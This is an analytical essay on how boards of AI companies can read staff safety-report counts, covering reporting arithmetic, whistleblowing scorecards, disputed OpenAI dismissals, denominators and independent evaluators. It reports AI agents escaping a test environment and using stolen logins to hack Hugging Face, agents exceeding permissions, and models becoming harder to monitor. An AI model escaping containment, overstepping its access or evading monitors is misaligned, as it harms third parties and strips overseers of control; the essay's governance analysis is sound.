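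Suppose staff have 200 concerns in a year, discussion settles 180, and staff formally report half of the other 20, so the company receives 10 reports. If managers listen less and discussion settles only 160, the company receives 20 reports, even though staff have the same number of concerns and are just as willing to report them. A low count could therefore also mean that managers resolve concerns well informally.

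Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of advanced models. If these received 40 alerts, 300 forum posts and 2 anonymous reports in a year, the company could truthfully give its board a total of 2, 42 or 342, depending on which channels it counted.

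AIWI, a campaign group for AI whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic's published policy for reporting these violations does not cover every kind of misconduct. AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know their companies' whistleblowing policies. If so, some concerns may go unreported even when employees are not afraid to raise them.

No leading AI company is known to publish how many safety reports its staff file. Outsiders therefore can't calculate these companies' reporting rates, and a board has no industry average to compare its own company's rate with.

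### What outside scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies in an index. For *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it asked the companies whether they had a whistleblowing policy and function for staff working on the most advanced AI, and whether anyone could read the policy without logging in. According to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), OpenAI had a public policy at the time and Anthropic did not. Anthropic has since published one, which should help its grade on that indicator even if its staff are no more willing to report than before.

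The institute also assesses the quality of the policies. A good policy probably helps, but Stafford Hospital met the national standards for governance while reports of understaffing there went largely unheeded. Knowing that a channel exists and what its rules are is not enough to tell how often staff use it or whether anyone acts on their reports.

*Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) draws on leaks and news stories. The entry for xAI includes documents that insiders leaked in 2025 about a project in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its AI. For DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, the institute found no public record of whistleblowing. DeepSeek's staff may have had nothing to expose, or they may have thought whistleblowing too dangerous. Leaks therefore have the same inversion problem as internal reports, in that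 a company could look better because its staff are more frightened.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its own investigation of the incident.

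OpenAI said in a statement that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

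The researchers gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for METR, says OpenAI told him it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been authorized to use the account for recruiting, had asked IT to remove her access, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

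Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models easy to monitor. The letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and consulted board members and senior executives. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also deny leaking information to the press about a new model.

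Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. But the effect on reporting depends mainly on what the remaining staff believe. The letter warns that if conduct that was normal a month ago can now lead to sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". It also says communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This describes a plausible chilling effect, but the description comes from former employees in a dispute with the company, who offer no measurement of the effect.

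OpenAI's policy protects staff who report to outside authorities, but its examples are all government bodies, such as regulators and Congress, and don't include outside evaluators like METR. The same policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A researcher who discusses a risk with an outside evaluator may therefore be doing their job or breaking the rules, depending on what the company has authorized. The letter asks OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organizations, and such rules might reassure staff more than another promise not to retaliate.

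### Why the next count would be ambiguous

Suppose OpenAI's staff had filed 20 safety reports in the quarter before the dismissals and 12 in the quarter after. Fear could explain the fall. But the earlier quarter followed a serious incident, so its count may have been unusually high. The company may also have made its test environments safer. And if the three researchers had raised more concerns than most people, their departure would reduce the count even if everyone else kept reporting at the same rate.

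Reports can also rise when staff feel less free to speak. People who no longer dare to question a launch in a meeting may send an anonymous report instead. In the earlier example, staff had 200 concerns, discussion settled 180, and half of the remaining 20 became formal reports. If discussion then settled only 140, and staff formally reported a quarter of the other 60, the company would receive 15 reports instead of 10, even though staff had become half as likely to report an unsettled concern.

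Automatically logged events would provide a better test. Suppose monitoring software recorded 40 cases of agents exceeding their permissions each quarter, and staff reported 20 of them in the quarter before the dismissals but only 8 in the quarter after. A change that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. This would be good evidence that staff had become less likely to report, though not necessarily out of fear, since they may see little reason to report what the software already records. The test also wouldn't cover concerns about a manager's decision, where fear probably has the most effect.

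### How far the hospital evidence carries over

A low report count is as ambiguous at an AI company as at a hospital, because the ambiguity comes from the arithmetic, which is the same for both. The claim that more reports go with a better culture applies much less well to AI companies. The relationship was weak even among English hospitals, and AI companies differ from them in ways that affect reporting.

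AI companies probably receive far fewer formal reports than English acute trusts. Even at the lowest reporting rate in the country, a trust would typically record hundreds of incidents a quarter. If an AI company with 5,000 employees matched NAVEX's median reporting rate and its overall share of health and safety reports, it would receive about five such reports a year, and none in roughly one quarter out of four. AI safety concerns are not the same as workplace health and safety reports, so this is only a rough guess. But if it is close, a quarter with no reports is almost no evidence about the company's level of risk.

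Hospital reports are also mostly about events, while many of the reports an AI company's board would care about are concerns. A nurse who reports a medication error may be admitting a mistake, whereas an engineer who says a release date leaves too little time for testing is criticizing a decision that someone more senior has probably already made. Support from a team manager may do less to encourage the engineer to report, because the engineer has more reason to worry about the executive who chose the date.

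The closest hospital parallel is probably the understaffing reports at Stafford, where nurses were also objecting to the results of management decisions. The number of reports from the worst ward fell while the ward was still in trouble, and the trust's total rose when staffing was improving. That history is a better warning for an AI board than the correlations between hospital reporting rates and staff surveys.

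It is unclear what full reporting of safety concerns would be, because two competent engineers can disagree about whether a test plan is adequate. OpenAI accepts in its policy that safety concerns can involve good-faith disagreement. Reviewers can check some concerns later. If an engineer warns that tests won't be finished before a launch, for example, reviewers can look up how many were finished by then. But they can't count all the decisions that should have raised concerns.

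Staff may also raise concerns in meetings, documents and chat channels that no reporting system counts. According to the letter from the three researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A reporting system could record the petition as no reports, one report or 394.

AI companies may have better records of events than hospitals do, because an AI agent's actions on a company's computers can be logged in full, while a nurse can give a late dose without leaving a trace. However, someone still has to recognize the problems in the logs, and Korbak and colleagues write that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. If monitoring catches 60 out of every 100 improper actions by one model but only 30 out of 100 by its successor, the count of detected improper actions will halve even if the successor commits just as many. The independent count would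 then have its own version of the inversion problem.

Researchers also can't check AI companies' reports against catastrophes, the outcome that worries people most. They could compare reporting rates with deaths at 148 English trusts, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and waiting for enough catastrophes to calculate a correlation would be unacceptable.

### Launches, evaluations and agents

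Staff at an AI company report several kinds of problem, and how often each kind arises depends on a different activity. The company therefore has no obvious equivalent of the bed day, which hospitals use to convert report counts into rates.

| Measure of activity | Reports it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | Concerns about release decisions | Concerns that stop a launch leave reports with no launch to divide by |
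| Safety evaluations | Dangerous behavior found in tests | Fewer tests lower both the reports and the denominator |
| Training runs | Problems during training | One very large run may carry more risk than hundreds of small experiments |
| Hours of AI agent work | Agents exceeding their permissions | An hour with internet access is riskier than an hour without it |

The second row is the most likely to mislead. If a company runs 200 evaluations one quarter and staff file 10 reports about the results, then runs 100 the next quarter and they file 5, the rate stays at 5 per 100 evaluations. Yet the company is looking half as hard, and the models may be just as dangerous. The number of evaluations measures the effort put into finding problems, so it is a poor denominator for a board that wants to know how many problems there are. The board should see that number separately.

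Launches have a different weakness, because hazards can arise long before a model is released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, escaped from a test environment. SB 53 also covers risks before release, requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Headcount becomes harder to interpret as AI agents take over more of the work. Suppose a company keeps 1,000 staff for two years, while its agents go from doing the work of 500 people to doing the work of 3,000:

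| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff safety reports | 15 | 20 |
| Reports per 100 staff | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Reports per 100 people's worth of work | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Judging by reports per head, staff seem to have become more willing to report or to be working in greater danger. But if hazards grow in proportion to the total work, there are about 2.7 times as many as before, and staff report half the share they did before. That share could fall even if staff aren't afraid to report, because each person now has four people's worth of work to monitor and will miss more hazards.

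That calculation assumes that an agent's work is as hazardous as a person's, which may not be true. A board could avoid the assumption by tracking reports about agents and reports about people's work separately, each with its own denominator.

AI agents could also file reports, and a company should keep these out of the staff count. Fear of dismissal wouldn't affect how many reports agents file, but a changed instruction or a new model could raise the number from zero to a thousand overnight.

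### Embedded evaluators as an independent count

Outside evaluators working inside an AI company could look for problems that staff hadn't reported, as reviewers of patient records do in hospitals. According to the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed on September 12, 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. With that access, they could take a random sample of agent logs, test results and launch decisions, list the problems they found, and check how many of them staff had reported.

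Suppose 40 reportable events happen in a quarter. Staff report 10 of them, and evaluators find 20 by searching the logs. If the two lists are independent, about 5 events will be on both, and the capture-recapture formula gives 10 × 20 ÷ 5 = 40, the correct total. But evaluators will also hear about problems from staff, probably from the same people who file reports. If that raises the overlap to 8, the formula gives only 25 events, and the board would think that staff had reported 40% of events instead of 25%.

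A random sample of logs is therefore more useful for this purpose than a list of whatever the evaluators came across, even though conversations with staff may lead them to the most serious problems. The evaluators should keep the sample and the list separate.

If OpenAI staff believe that Korbak was dismissed for talking to METR, they may file fewer reports and also tell evaluators less. The counts from both sources would then fall together and seem to confirm each other. Log samples would be less affected, unless the company also restricted which logs the evaluators could see. The letter expresses concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving auditors much less access. A board should know how many systems the evaluators examined and which ones they couldn't, since a smaller search will usually find fewer events.

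Evaluators' reports can also end up in the company's own count. According to AIWI, Anthropic's policy seems to let research partners and evaluation organizations use its channel for reporting violations. If an evaluator files 6 reports there, a board could mistake the increase for greater openness among staff, and any comparison between the company's list and the evaluator's would count those findings twice.

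Concerns that staff kept to themselves won't appear in the logs. To find those, evaluators could interview a random sample of staff in confidence and ask what worried them in the past quarter and whom they told. Evaluators would be better placed than managers to promise confidentiality, but only if the company couldn't find out who said what.

### A specimen board page

The page below is for an invented company that grew from 1,900 to 2,000 staff between two quarters and had 8 launches in the first and 7 in the second. The reports come from all its formal channels. Someone outside the teams involved grades each report's potential severity.

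| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff safety reports | 20 (12 incident reports, 8 concerns) | 14 (9 incident reports, 5 concerns) |
| Reports per 100 staff | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Reports per launch | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Reports with high potential severity | 4 | 4 |
| Share filed anonymously | 20% (4 of 20) | 57% (8 of 14) |
| Median time to a substantive response | 11 days | 24 days |
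| Concerns known to have gone outside the company | 0 | 2 |
| Staff with a safety concern they had told nobody about (survey estimate) | 95 (55–160) | 200 (140–285) |

The board can't draw a conclusion from the first three rows, although a conventional dashboard would show them in green. A fall this large in reports per head would happen by chance about 16% of the time, and even if chance were ruled out, the board couldn't tell what had caused the fall. The four severe reports in each quarter are too few to show a trend.

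The anonymous share is more informative than the total number of reports. Staff filed 16 reports under their own names last quarter and only 6 this quarter, while anonymous reports doubled. Chance would produce a shift at least this large only about 3% of the time. The most likely explanation is that staff have become more afraid to be identified, although a campaign to advertise the anonymous line could have had a similar effect.

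Slow responses may discourage further reports, though they don't show that anyone is afraid. The two concerns raised outside the company suggest that some staff don't expect an answer inside it. The true number of outside reports could be higher, since staff who contact a regulator may not tell their employer. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, they don't have to.

The last row comes from an anonymous survey of 400 randomly chosen staff. Last quarter 240 replied, and 12 of them had a concern they had told nobody about. This quarter 260 replied, and 26 had such a concern. The estimates apply those shares to the whole workforce, and the ranges allow for chance but not for differences between people who replied and people who didn't. The 200 staff may have only a few different concerns among them, so the figure estimates the number of people with an untold concern, not the number of separate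 problems.

Taken together, these figures point to suppression. Other combinations would lead to different conclusions:

| What the board sees | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Fewer reports, fewer unreported concerns, and evaluators who search as hard as before find fewer events | Safety |
| Fewer reports, with more anonymous reports and more unreported concerns | Suppression |
| Fewer reports, but evaluators find as many events as before | Lower reporting propensity, from suppression or from staff noticing less |
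| More reports and fewer unreported concerns, but evaluators find as many events as before | More openness, with hazards unchanged |
| More reports, and evaluators who search as hard as before find more events | More danger |
| More or fewer reports, with no change in the other rows | Nothing |
| No reports, and no survey or independent count | Nothing |

A board that received only what SB 53 requires might see far less than this. If 2 of the 14 reports met the law's definition, the directors would receive only those two disclosures and the company's responses, and could easily conclude that staff had little to report.

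The page should also show how many people answered the survey. If the number of respondents dropped from 260 to 120, and only 4 of the 120 had an unreported concern, the estimate would fall from 200 staff to about 67. This apparent improvement might occur because the staff with the most to say had stopped answering.
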